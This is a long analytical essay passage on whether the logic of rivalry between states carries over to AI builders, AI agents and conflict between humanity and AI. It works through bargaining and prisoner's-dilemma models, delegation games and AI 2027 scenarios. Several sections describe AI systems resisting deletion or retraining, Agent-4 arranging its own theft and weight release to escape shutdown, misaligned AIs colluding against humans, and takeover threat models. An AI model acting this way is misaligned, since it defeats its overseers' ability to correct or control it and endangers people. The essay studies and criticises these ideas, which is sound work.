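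The philosopher Simon Goldstein has studied conflict between AI and humanity in the most detail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he places his analysis broadly in the realist tradition because he looks for causes of war in the relative power of the two sides. He uses a bargaining model that James Fearon and other political scientists developed for wars between states. In the model, two sides want the same resources and can either divide them peacefully or fight for all of them, destroying some in the process.

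Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning and that a war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side can then expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%, such as a 50–50 split. Since war always destroys something, the model implies that such a bargain exists whenever the two sides agree on their chances of winning. Goldstein asks what could stop humanity and AI from reaching it or keeping to it.

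One obstacle is poor information. If each side in the example believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% of the pot from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI. Scores on multiple-choice tests do not show the odds of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars to learn from. People may also be overconfident because they cannot imagine AI as anything but obedient, and both sides would have reasons to bluff.

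Another obstacle is a shift in power. Suppose humanity and AI would have even chances of winning a war today, but AI will soon have a 90% chance. After the shift, AI could expect 72% of the pot from a war, so no peaceful settlement would leave humanity with more than 28%. Humanity can expect 40% by fighting now. If humanity cares mostly about what happens after the shift, it has a reason to attack early, and AI has a reason to strike first. AI could promise to be generous later, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

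Goldstein expects such shifts because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and because they may help design their successors. Some of the most obvious bargains would also change the balance of power. AI would become weaker if it accepted an off switch and stronger if humanity let it improve itself. Whichever side made such a concession would be in a worse position the next time they bargained.

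Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how a war grows more than how it starts. Two enemies may both prefer a limited war to a total one, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they often manage this without talking, by settling on an obvious limit, such as not crossing a shoreline or not using nuclear weapons. He called these limits focal points. Many of them work because each side has something similar to lose. A state that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own, but AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare. Goldstein suggests, among other things, giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

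This is a theory of war without a higher authority, but the actors are humanity and AI. Goldstein's argument does not require AI systems to live in anarchy among themselves, and he explains how they might escape it. They could pool their money, vote online, and pay for police forces to protect ordinary AI systems from rogue agents. Eventually they could collect taxes by force, which would amount to a government. Goldstein says AI systems could also fight without a government, as rebels do in a civil war, provided that enough of them acted together.

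A remedy for conflict among AI agents may aggravate conflict between agents and people, or the reverse. Hendrycks suggests helping agents verify one another's intentions and make credible commitments, so that they have less reason to fight. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a wide range of designs, so that they find it harder to act together. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because the mob cannot coordinate. If agents could trust one another completely, they would be safer from each other, but misaligned ones might be better able to combine against people.

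### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

Goldstein's work with the legal scholar Peter Salib concerns the same two sides but gives law a larger role. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers agents that are partly misaligned, able to reason strategically, and powerful enough to have a chance, but no certainty, of winning a conflict. Under present law, such an agent is its developer's property. The developer will usually want to replace or retrain it, because any effort it puts into its own goals is a loss to the company. The agent has a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve those goals if it is deleted.

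In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. For AIs, it means permanently stopping humans from interfering. The payoffs, with humans first, are:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein assume that it is better to attack than to be attacked, and they note that other assumptions would make the game milder. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), for example, treats the conflict between an AGI and human authorities as an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma.

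Threatening AIs with punishment would not help much in the prisoner's dilemma, because they already expect humans to destroy them. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose that humans exploit AIs without destroying them. AIs will obey only if this leaves them with more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans will prefer it to ignoring AIs only if they keep more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, humans can give AIs 1,500 and satisfy both conditions. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer satisfies both. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting the right.

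Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could not rely on a contract in which humanity promised not to destroy it, because it could not sue once destroyed. But it could sell a medical discovery for computing time, and then keep making such deals. Over time, both sides could gain more from trade than either would win by fighting. The game would then become a trust dilemma, in which each side keeps the peace only if it expects the other to. The proposal would fail if AI became so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war, or if people no longer had anything worth trading.

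There is a government in the original situation that Salib and Goldstein describe, although they call it a "state of nature", which suggests anarchy. If an agent resisted its owner, the police, the courts and perhaps the army would help the owner. The agent's problem is that the government protects only the owner. Salib and Goldstein reject the realist picture for this reason, writing that the domestic actors in their account "do not exist in a state of anarchy". Their remedy also depends on the government, which has to enforce the contracts.

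Their model also does not describe how agents would treat one another, since it combines all AIs into a single player. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this may be realistic at first. If the first AGI ran as millions of copies with identical goals, and the copies could coordinate, they would act as one. Humanity could then face a serious conflict with AI without any anarchy among agents, because the copies would count as a single agent in the theory.

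The three contests therefore differ in these ways:

| Contest | Actors | What they compete for | Missing authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder race | Companies and governments that develop AI | More capable AI, sooner than their rivals | For governments, a world government. Companies in one country have a government above them |
| Agent anarchy | AI agents dealing with one another | Computing power, money and other means of staying safe | One that protects agents from each other and enforces their agreements |
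| Humanity against AI | Humanity and misaligned AI, each treated as one side | Control of resources, and whether people can shut AI down or retrain it | One that both sides can rely on. Human governments exist but side with the owners |

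## How arguments move from one set of actors to the other

The builder race, agent anarchy and the conflict between humanity and AI involve different actors, but writers can describe all of them in the same words. "Actors", "rivals" and "powers" may mean governments in one sentence and AI agents in the next. Consider this argument:

1. Actors that cannot trust one another and have no authority above them must compete for power.
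2. The leading actors in AI cannot trust one another and have no authority above them.
3. Therefore, the leading actors in AI must compete for power.

The argument is valid if "actors" means the same thing in every line. A reader can test this by replacing the word with the specific actors meant in each line and asking whether each premise is still believable. If the actors are the American and Chinese governments, a realist can defend both premises, but the conclusion concerns only those governments. If the actors are AI agents throughout, the evidence that realists collected about states does not support the premises. If the premises concern governments and the conclusion concerns AI agents, the conclusion does not follow without another premise connecting the two.

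An argument that fails this test may still have a true conclusion, and its author may be able to repair it. Medical researchers often reason from mice to people, and their reasoning is sound when they can say which organ or process works the same way in both. Writers on AI can likewise reason from states to agents if they say what the two must have in common, and some do. Five inferences from their work show what they need to state.

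### An agent that serves a state

Hendrycks writes that agents that advise political leaders or help to run a military "would seek power for the same reasons that states today seek power". Spelled out, the inference is:

1. States seek power because they want to survive and no higher authority will protect them.
2. Some AI agents will advise states or help to run their armed forces.
3. Therefore, those agents will seek power for the same reasons.

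Here the agent inherits a motive from its principal, the person, company or state on whose behalf it acts. That would happen if the agent shared its principal's goals or fate, but working for a state guarantees neither.

Suppose an AI system helps run France's air defences. If it wants what France wants, it will recommend more missiles, but to gain power for France rather than for itself. It would even welcome being replaced by a better system, since that would make France safer.

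Suppose instead that the system wants to keep running and would be deleted if France were defeated. It now has a reason to strengthen France, but also a reason to hide a copy of itself abroad, which France would not want. If a conqueror would keep the system running because it is useful, the system might lose nothing from a French defeat. These three systems do the same job for the same state, but one is a loyal instrument, one is a possible rival to its own government, and one has little stake in whether France wins.

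Hendrycks makes a similar move when he argues that an agent may be left unprotected if a competitor destroys the company that runs it. This argument is better than the one about states because it concerns the loss of a protector and not only the transfer of a motive. But the agent is left unprotected only if nobody else takes over when the company fails. Creditors might sell the model to another company, which might go on running it.

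Hendrycks lists the desire to survive as a separate condition, which is part of what the inference requires, but he does not explain why the agent's survival should depend on its principal's.

### The same game with different players

Goldstein does not need agents to inherit anything, since his bargaining model could describe any two sides. The AI side could be a single superintelligent system, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a government of many different AIs. What these agents are like, Goldstein writes, will "matter less than the structures of the game they are playing". The inference from states is then:

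1. Some features of a conflict, such as a rapid shift in power, can lead two rational states to war.
2. A conflict that involves AI systems can have the same features.
3. Therefore, those features can lead to war when AI systems are involved, whatever the systems are like.

This is how game theory normally works, and it is legitimate as long as the actors, their options and their payoffs match. Goldstein states much of what this match requires. He limits his analysis to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He also assumes that both sides mostly act rationally. He says the model would not apply to a vastly stronger AI, which would have as little need to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants.

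Even within these limits, a single AI system and a poorly coordinated group of systems could start the same war but have very different prospects of ending it. A single system could accept a peace settlement and keep to it. Goldstein thinks that poorly coordinated systems could still fight a guerrilla war, but such a group might have no member that could accept a settlement on behalf of the rest.

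Goldstein's own treatment of limited war also shows how much the players matter. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it sees more than a 50% chance that its opponent will. The payoffs do not determine that chance, which may depend on whether the two sides share focal points. Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would not. If he is right, two pairs of opponents could face the same payoffs, and one pair would limit the war while the other did not.

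Goldstein's paper is about conflict between AI and humanity, and applying its results to conflict between two AI systems would take further argument. He expects shifts in power because AI improves and people do not, but two AI systems that improved at the same rate would keep the same chances of defeating each other. He expects disagreement about who would win partly because people are made of carbon and AI systems run on silicon, so a biological weapon might not harm the AI, and because AI systems might make decisions within nanoseconds. These differences may be much smaller between two AI systems.

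### Whose victory is it?

People discussing a race to build AI often treat an AI as part of the country that built it. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies security at Georgia Tech, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction in a popular essay that AGI will "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and will "be able to overthrow the U.S. government". The first phrase implies that someone possesses the AGI, because an advantage has to belong to somebody. The second could describe either a weapon that someone uses or an actor in its own right.

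The scenario *AI 2027* contains a very clear example of the inference. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and wants to stop using it while they investigate. But DeepCent is only two months behind. A pause could give China the lead in AI, "and with it, control over the future". In premises:

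1. The country with the most capable AI will control the future.
2. If OpenBrain pauses, China will have the most capable AI.
3. Therefore, if OpenBrain pauses, China will control the future.

The first premise is believable only if the country controls its AI. Otherwise, the country with the most capable AI might be the first to lose control of one. Leaving this assumption unstated is odd at this point in the story, because the safety team has just produced evidence that OpenBrain does not control Agent-4.

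In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city cannot learn what is inside its own horse by watching its neighbours hurry.

She argues that people can race even when speed doesn't serve their own interests. She compares them to chess champions who play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The distinction matters because builders use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others. They also use it to justify giving up on agreements, presuming that their rivals have too much to gain from racing to ever stop.

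A neighbour's treasure could be a real threat, so the image does not prove that a city should leave its horse outside. Suppose a city gains 10 from treasure and loses 100 from soldiers, and each horse has a 10% chance of holding soldiers rather than treasure. A city with no rivals should leave the horse outside, because pulling it in would lose 1 on average. Now suppose a neighbour is pulling in a horse, and the city loses 5 if only the neighbour gets treasure. The city should now pull in its own horse, because it loses about 1.5 on average with a horse and 4.5 without one. But if the chance of soldiers is 20%, it loses about 13 with a horse and 4 without one, so it should leave the horse outside no matter how fast its neighbour pulls.

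Armstrong and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman, and Hendrycks and colleagues do state the premise about control, since they all allow for a winner whose AI fails or escapes. In AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, American officials also recognise that if the United States goes ahead with a misaligned AI, the AI will win instead of either country, and they order OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

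### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in the "race" ending the officials reason differently. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals and not OpenBrain's. China has a misaligned AI of its own, DeepCent-2. From then on, the story of the governments and the story of their AIs diverge:

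| Year | The United States and China | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | Each speeds up its military build-up out of fear of the other | They agree to support each other's interests against humans, while each warns its own country's military about the other country |
| 2029 | They end the arms race with a treaty and replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1 | They design Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals |
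| 2030 | They let Consensus-1 expand into areas where people live | Consensus-1, acting on the goals it inherited from them, kills almost everyone |

The rivalry between the governments is at its worst when their AIs have already reached an agreement. DeepCent-2 works for China but does not share China's hostility toward the United States. It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do if it had the chance. The two AIs have different goals and are not natural allies, but neither wants to fight the other.

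The two AIs also have an option that realist theory does not give to states. They design a third AI whose goal is to carry out their agreement, and let it replace them both, so that neither has to rely on the other's promises. *AI 2027* explains in a box that neither side could easily back out, because a side that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own systems that already ran the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the design work is impossible today, because it requires a reliable way to give a superintelligent AI chosen goals.

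The deal may be less attractive than they suggest. *AI 2027 Response*, an online reply, objects that a model's values are mixed up with the rest of its workings, so it may be impractical to transfer them to a successor. If so, the two AIs might prefer to fight, or to agree on a lottery in which the loser is eliminated.

It does not matter much here which of these outcomes is more likely, because a scenario can serve as a counterexample without being evidence of what AI agents would do. If two states can be bitter rivals while their AIs cooperate, rivalry between states does not by itself imply rivalry between their AIs, so someone who expects the AIs to fight has to give a reason that concerns the AIs.

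In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which also centres on a deal between the United States and China. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the two countries make a verified agreement to prevent runaway improvement in AI, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment. In this story governments make the deal, and it restrains AI. A headline such as "rival powers agree to end AI arms race" would fit both this scenario, in which people keep control, and the earlier one, in which they die.

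### Will many AIs keep the strongest in check?

Some writers find comfort in the prospect of many powerful AIs, and Hendrycks suggests that AI agents might balance against one another as states do. As a prediction, this becomes:

1. When one state grows much stronger than the others, the others tend to combine against it.
2. There will be many powerful AI systems.
3. Therefore, if one AI system grows much stronger than the others, the others will tend to combine against it.

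States can balance against one another because they are separate actors, and they have a reason to do so because each would lose something under another's rule. Having many AI systems does not guarantee either condition. A million copies of one model with the same goals might have no more reason to check one another than soldiers in the same army. Two different models might also prefer to share what they can gain, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do.

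The follow-up scenario from AI Futures shows how easily counting states can mislead. Threatened with shutdown, Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers steal it, then releases its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to the world. It offers its services to dozens of governments, warning that the United States will otherwise dominate them. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse American conditions and begin to use Agent-4. Iran attacks an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates.

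When many weaker countries use new AIs to resist the strongest country, this looks like textbook balancing among states. But the AIs are all copies of Agent-4, so a single agent gains influence over one country's weapons after another. The AIs would therefore not keep one another in check, even if the governments hoped they would.

The story also includes some real balancing. Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to people, has different goals from Agent-4 and enough computing power to resist it. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, think they have only about a 10% chance of taking over, so they negotiate. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. People escape destruction because they have an AI on their side, but they lose the other three quarters of space.

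The three AIs build a more powerful AI to enforce the agreement. AI Futures compares it to a government that stops neighbours from stealing from each other. AI Futures also states the premise that links the two cases, which is that everyone subject to such an enforcer needs to be able to trust it. The three AIs can trust it because they designed it. Many human leaders also trust it, but they are wrong to, because they do not know everything it will enforce.

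In a more hopeful version of the argument, common in online discussion, people might gain influence among AIs by joining coalitions, as small states often do, even if most of the AIs were misaligned. This requires that some of the AIs have a use for people as allies or a reason to protect them. Critics point out that European states balanced against one another for centuries and still divided most of Africa between them. The balance of power protected the states that had a place in it, but African kingdoms could not count on the same protection.

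Hendrycks says only that AI agents may reach such an equilibrium. In his paper with colleagues, he also applies the idea of a balance of power to states, warning that AI could upset that balance and make a war between great powers more likely. The two uses are compatible, since a balance among states might collapse while one among AI agents held, or the reverse.

### Distrusting rivals and trusting the AI

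The remaining inference goes from distrust among people to trust in AI. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk in Beijing in March 2025, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described two questions he routinely asks people who lead the development of AI (Harari, 2025). He first asks why they are moving so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them reply that it would be better to go carefully, but that they cannot trust their human competitors to slow down too, so the most ruthless people would win. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AIs they are developing, the same people assure him that they could.

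*Yuval Noah Harari on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces part of a *WIRED* interview in which Harari gives nearly the same account of the answer about competitors. He does not say in the talk how many people he asked or who they were, so his remark is based on conversations, not a survey.

Harari calls the two answers a paradox. They do not contradict each other, since someone can distrust a competitor and trust a machine. A problem arises if the builders' confidence in the machine depends on their fear of the competitor:

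1. We cannot trust our human rivals to slow down if we do.
2. If we slow down and they do not, they will build superintelligent AI first and dominate the world.
3. Therefore, we must build it first.
4. Therefore, we can trust the AI that we build.

Only the last line concerns the AI's goals or behaviour. A competitor's ruthlessness is not evidence that one's own AI is safe. At most, fear of rivals could justify building an untrusted AI as the lesser evil, and even that would require judging how dangerous the AI is.

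Harari does not claim that the builders derive one answer from the other. They might have independent reasons for their confidence, since a company designs and tests its own AI but cannot design or test a foreign government. To justify that confidence, they would need evidence from tests or from an understanding of how the model works, and Harari doubts that such evidence exists. He argues that people have thousands of years of experience with one another but almost none with AI, and that even primitive AIs can already lie and manipulate. He accepts that developers can try to design AI to be safe, but expects a system that learns by itself to change in ways they did not foresee.

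"Together, humans can control AI", Harari told the audience, but if they fight one another, AI will control them. Trust between people could remove the pressure to hurry and give researchers more time, but this would lead to control of AI only if they used that time to find a method that works. Harari is more cautious about how AIs would treat each other. He does not infer from human history that they would be rivals or allies, and says it is even harder to predict what millions of superintelligent agents would do among themselves than what they would do among people.

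### Anarchy and hegemony in *Genesis*

Authors who don't say which actors they mean can also look inconsistent. In the security chapter of *Genesis* (2024), a book about AI and human affairs, Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt expect states to rush to be first with AGI. Lindsay finds the chapter "riddled with contradiction" and says it predicts both anarchy and hegemony. He invokes the rule of logic that anything follows from a contradiction. If the chapter contradicted itself, readers could use it to support any forecast.

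The sentence that Lindsay quotes about anarchy and hegemony does not contradict itself. The book argues that if the future is a competition to reach a single dominant intelligence, humanity will probably either "lose control of an existential race among multiple actors" or come under the "supreme hegemony" of a victor free of the traditional checks. These are alternatives, so the forecast is not very precise, but it is consistent. The rule that Lindsay cites applies to asserting a claim together with its denial.

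Lindsay also contrasts the book's claim that leaders could not trust their best intelligence with its claim that machines will kill with very little uncertainty. Both claims can be true, because a government can have a missile that hits its target precisely and still not know how advanced a rival's secret AI project is.

The authors also separate the actors more carefully than his criticism suggests. In an essay related to the book, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they consider a world where humans are still the major actors, even if AI advises them. They expect countries there to keep some stability through shared norms. If AI instead became a practically independent set of political and military entities, they expect an "uncharted disequilibrium" to replace the old balance of power. The security dilemma they describe belongs to the human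 case because it concerns what a person or government with superintelligent AI would fear from a rival who also had it.

The weakness of the sentence in *Genesis* is its ambiguity. The "multiple actors" in the race are most naturally read as states or companies, but the "victor" could be either the winning state or the dominant intelligence itself. If it is the state, the prediction of hegemony depends on that state controlling its AI, whereas if it is the AI, every state in the race has lost.

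## How competition among builders can and cannot pass to their agents

Two builders can be bitter rivals while their agents get along, as with the governments and AIs in *AI 2027*. But builders still strongly influence how their agents behave. They train the agents, send them to deal with other people's agents, decide how long to test them, and replace the ones that disappoint. Competition can affect each of these decisions, so it can change the agents even when it does not make them rivals.

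### When agents act for different principals

The most direct link is delegation, in which a principal gives an agent a task and the agent must deal with agents that work for somebody else. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) treats this as two games played with the same moves. It defines a delegation game as *D* = (*S*, *u*, *û*), where *S* contains every combination of actions the agents could take, *u* gives the value of each combination to each agent, and *û* gives its value to each principal. Only the agents choose actions, and their choices determine what the principals get.

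Things can go wrong with agents in two ways. In a control failure, an agent does not act as its principal would like, because it has different goals or because it is incompetent. In a cooperation failure, agents work badly together, which can happen even if each one is faithful to its principal.

In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a road along the beach. Each car's objective gives it 6 points for the autobahn and 2 for the beach. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 points on the autobahn or 2 at the beach. The passengers have preferences of their own. With the first car or passenger listed first, the payoffs are:

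| Routes | Cars | Passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both take the autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First takes the autobahn, second the beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First takes the beach road, second the autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores more on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first car had taken the beach road, the passengers would have got 4 and 6. This is partly a control failure, since the first passenger would rather see the sea than sit in traffic. A car with that passenger's preferences would have taken the beach road and left the autobahn clear. It is also a cooperation failure, because the cars score 3 each when both take the autobahn but would average 4 if they took turns on it.

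To measure how well an agent's preferences match its principal's, Sourbut and colleagues first put both sets of payoffs on a common scale, because the same preferences can be written as different numbers, just as the same temperature can in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They define alignment as 1 − ½*m*(*û*ᵥ − *u*ᵥ), where *û*ᵥ and *u*ᵥ are the rescaled payoffs and *m* measures the size of the difference. An agent scores 1 if it has the same preferences as its principal and 0 if it has the opposite ones. In their worked example, the first car scores one third and the second five sixths.

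Even if each principal controls its agent perfectly, both principals can get a bad result. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if neither does. If only one agent cooperates, its principal gets 0 and the other principal gets 1. Faithful, competent agents will both refuse to cooperate, so each principal will get 0.01 when it could have had 0.99. With other payoffs, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game.

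Even agents with nearly identical preferences can end up in this position. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers separately claim compensation for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays both the lower claim, but adds a small bonus for whoever made it and deducts a small penalty from the other. Both travellers want the lower claim to be high, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only stable result is for both to claim the minimum. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows, the travellers' preferences become almost the same while the loss approaches its maximum.

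They also put an upper limit on the principals' losses by adding together the agents' misalignment, individual mistakes and failures to cooperate. A further term covers efficient compromises that favour one side more than the principals' total welfare would require.

To check these results, they generated random delegation games, the simplest of which had about ten possible outcomes each. They varied one of four quantities while holding the other three at 0.9 out of 1: each agent's alignment with its principal, each agent's competence, the similarity of the agents' preferences, and the agents' ability to cooperate. The principals did better on average as any of the four increased, and in these small games preferences mattered more than abilities. The general pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limit became less precise.

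In a second set of experiments, they tried to estimate the four quantities from samples of play. Preferences were much easier to estimate than abilities. Someone who has only seen two agents act together cannot tell how well either would do alone, and vice versa. The games were all random tables of payoffs, so the experiments test the mathematics and do not measure how aligned or cooperative real AI systems are.

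In the model, every principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. In practice, a company may use thousands of agents, two rival companies may rent copies of the same model, and people may step in when they dislike what an agent is doing. Sourbut and colleagues also leave aside how principals might choose their agents in response to one another. The distinction between the two games still shows exactly what rivalry between builders does and does not imply about their agents.

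### Rival builders with friendly agents, and the reverse

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two builders each have an agent that can either restrain its side or race. In the first three cases, the builders are rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. Each builder gets 3 if both sides show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one side races, its builder gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Faithful agents have the same payoffs as the builders, so both race and the builders get 2 each.

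Now suppose the agents share a goal that racing serves, such as a world with as many computer chips as possible, no matter who owns them. They get 4 each if both race, 2 each if only one does, and 0 if neither does. As before, both agents race and the builders get 2 each, but the agents are not rivals, because each gains when the other races.

The agents might instead both prefer caution, so that each gets 3 if neither side races, 1 if one side does and 0 if both do. Each agent then does better by restraining its side, whatever the other does. So neither side races, and the builders get 3 each, more than faithful agents would have got for them.

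In the last case, the builders have these cautious preferences but their agents are rivals. For example, the builders might be close allies who both dread an accident, while each agent wants to be the most capable system in the world. Both agents race, so the builders get a payoff of 0.

The alignment scores in this table use the version of the measure that Sourbut and colleagues chose for their experiments:

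| Builders | Agents | Alignment | What the agents do | Each builder gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals | Faithful, so also rivals | 1 | Both race | 2 |
| Rivals | Share a goal that racing serves | 0.19 | Both race | 2 |
| Rivals | Share a preference for caution | 0.41 | Both restrain | 3 |
| Share a preference for caution | Rivals | 0.41 | Both race | 0 |

An observer who saw two agents racing could not tell which of the three situations they were in. Offering the agents an enforceable agreement to hold back could help distinguish them. Rival agents would accept, because they would get 3 each instead of 2, but agents that both wanted more chips would refuse, because they would get nothing instead of 4. An authority that could enforce agreements between agents, the remedy realism suggests for anarchy, would therefore help in two of the situations but not the third. If the agents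 share a goal that their builders reject, the builders need to retrain or replace them.

The offer would still not show whether the agents were faithful to their builders, because rival agents would accept it whether their builders were rivals or allies. To find out, an observer would have to know what the builders wanted.

Alignment does not predict the builders' payoff either. Perfectly aligned agents bring the builders 2 each, while agents with an alignment score of 0.41 bring them 3 each in one case and 0 in another. This means that better control over each agent will not by itself end a race between builders who want to race. It does not count against aligning agents, because the builders who got 3 were lucky that their agents disobeyed in a helpful direction, and an agent that ignores its instructions about racing may ignore others that matter more.

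### Choosing an agent to gain an advantage

So far we have taken the builders' agents as given. But a builder might also choose an agent whose goals differ from its own because of the effect on a rival. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build a large datacentre in a region with enough customers for one. If neither builds, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both build, each loses 2. The first company hands the decision to an agent that pursues only market share and will build no matter what, and makes sure the second company knows this. The second company's best response is to stay out, because getting 1 is better than losing 2. The first company therefore gets 5 by appointing an agent more aggressive than itself.

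But the second company can do the same. If both appoint such agents at the same time, both build and both lose 2. Competition between the companies has then produced agents more hostile to each other than the companies were. An observer who inferred the companies' aims from their agents would overestimate how much the companies wanted a fight.

The tactic works only if the rival can see what the agent will do and believes that nobody will overrule it. If the first company could cancel the datacentre at the last minute, the second would have less reason to stay out. A builder that wants this advantage therefore has a reason to give up some control over its agent, though it may later regret it.

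Strategic delegation can also reduce rivalry. Suppose that two builders in a prisoner's dilemma each appoint an agent that holds back if it can confirm that the other agent will too, and races otherwise. Both sides would hold back, and neither builder could gain by appointing an agent that always races, because the other agent would race in response. People find it hard to make such promises believable because nobody can inspect their intentions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could make commitments that people cannot, and cites work on agents that base their choices on predictions of what other agents will do.

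According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on cooperation, experiments suggest that delegating a decision to an autonomous agent works as a commitment. Participants cannot change course halfway through a game, so they are less able to react emotionally to what others do. But the review also cites several studies in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. Delegation itself therefore does not consistently promote peace or conflict. Much depends on the agent's instructions and on what others can learn about them.

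A builder may also be unable to reverse its choice. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that an agent's preferences could change during a game, and that the agent might change them deliberately to help achieve its present goals. People could try to reprogram it, but it might resist. A company that chose an aggressive agent to win one contest could still have that agent after the contest ended.

### What does competition select?

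Competition could also shape agents without anyone choosing their traits. In 2023 Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI systems and favour selfish ones. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own design at the expense of others, intentionally or not.

Natural selection can happen outside biology. It only requires that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three conditions, because there will be many different agents, developers base new systems on old ones, and people copy the agents that work best.

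He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to determine which agents those are. If one firm tells its agent not to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent has more options. It will sometimes make more money, so other firms may copy it. An agent that is deeply embedded in a company's daily work is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. Agents that break the law or resist deactivation can therefore become common even if nobody wants them.

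Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, describes a broader version of this process, which he calls value erosion. Whenever something valuable, such as safety, privacy or equality, gets in the way of winning, competition creates pressure to sacrifice it. In the long run, this could lead to the spread of organisations, countries or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He argues that competition has often been good for people because industrial machinery made human labour more valuable and countries came to need educated and free citizens. If AI replaces workers instead of making them more productive, the same competition could have the opposite effect.

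Organisations, countries and AIs are different units, and a trait that helps one to spread can hinder another. A company succeeds by earning enough to survive and grow, a model succeeds as a product when more people use it, and a single running copy of the model persists if nobody shuts it down. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, noting that Google Chrome spread because users liked its features, while Microsoft eventually retired Internet Explorer. But people routinely close Chrome, and a browser that kept running when they tried to close it would soon lose its users. Chrome spread as a product partly because its individual copies did nothing to preserve themselves. A coding agent that finishes its task and shuts down cleanly might spread for the same reason.

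Political scientists have had a similar argument about states. Waltz did not need to assume that every state was rational, because he thought competition would largely produce the same behavior. States that neglected their security would fall behind, and others would copy the successful ones, as firms do in a market. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) finds two problems with this reasoning.

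Rendall argues that states survive too easily for the need to survive to explain how great powers behave. States as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all manage it. Becoming a great power and remaining one is harder, and he argues that this favours states that behave as if they wanted influence more than security. Sweden gave up great-power politics and had three fairly quiet centuries. Prussia kept competing and rose to dominate Germany, but this eventually led to two failed bids for mastery of Europe and the partition of Germany. Rendall compares the great powers to gamblers at a casino's top tables, who are there because they were willing to bet heavily, not necessarily because gambling is a safe way to make a living.

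The same could be true of AI companies. A cautious company might be more likely to survive, while a reckless one might have a small chance of becoming dominant. If several companies were reckless, the leader might well be one whose risks had paid off, and most people would use its agents. The design of those agents would then reflect the company's recklessness, even though taking such risks had ruined most of the companies that tried it.

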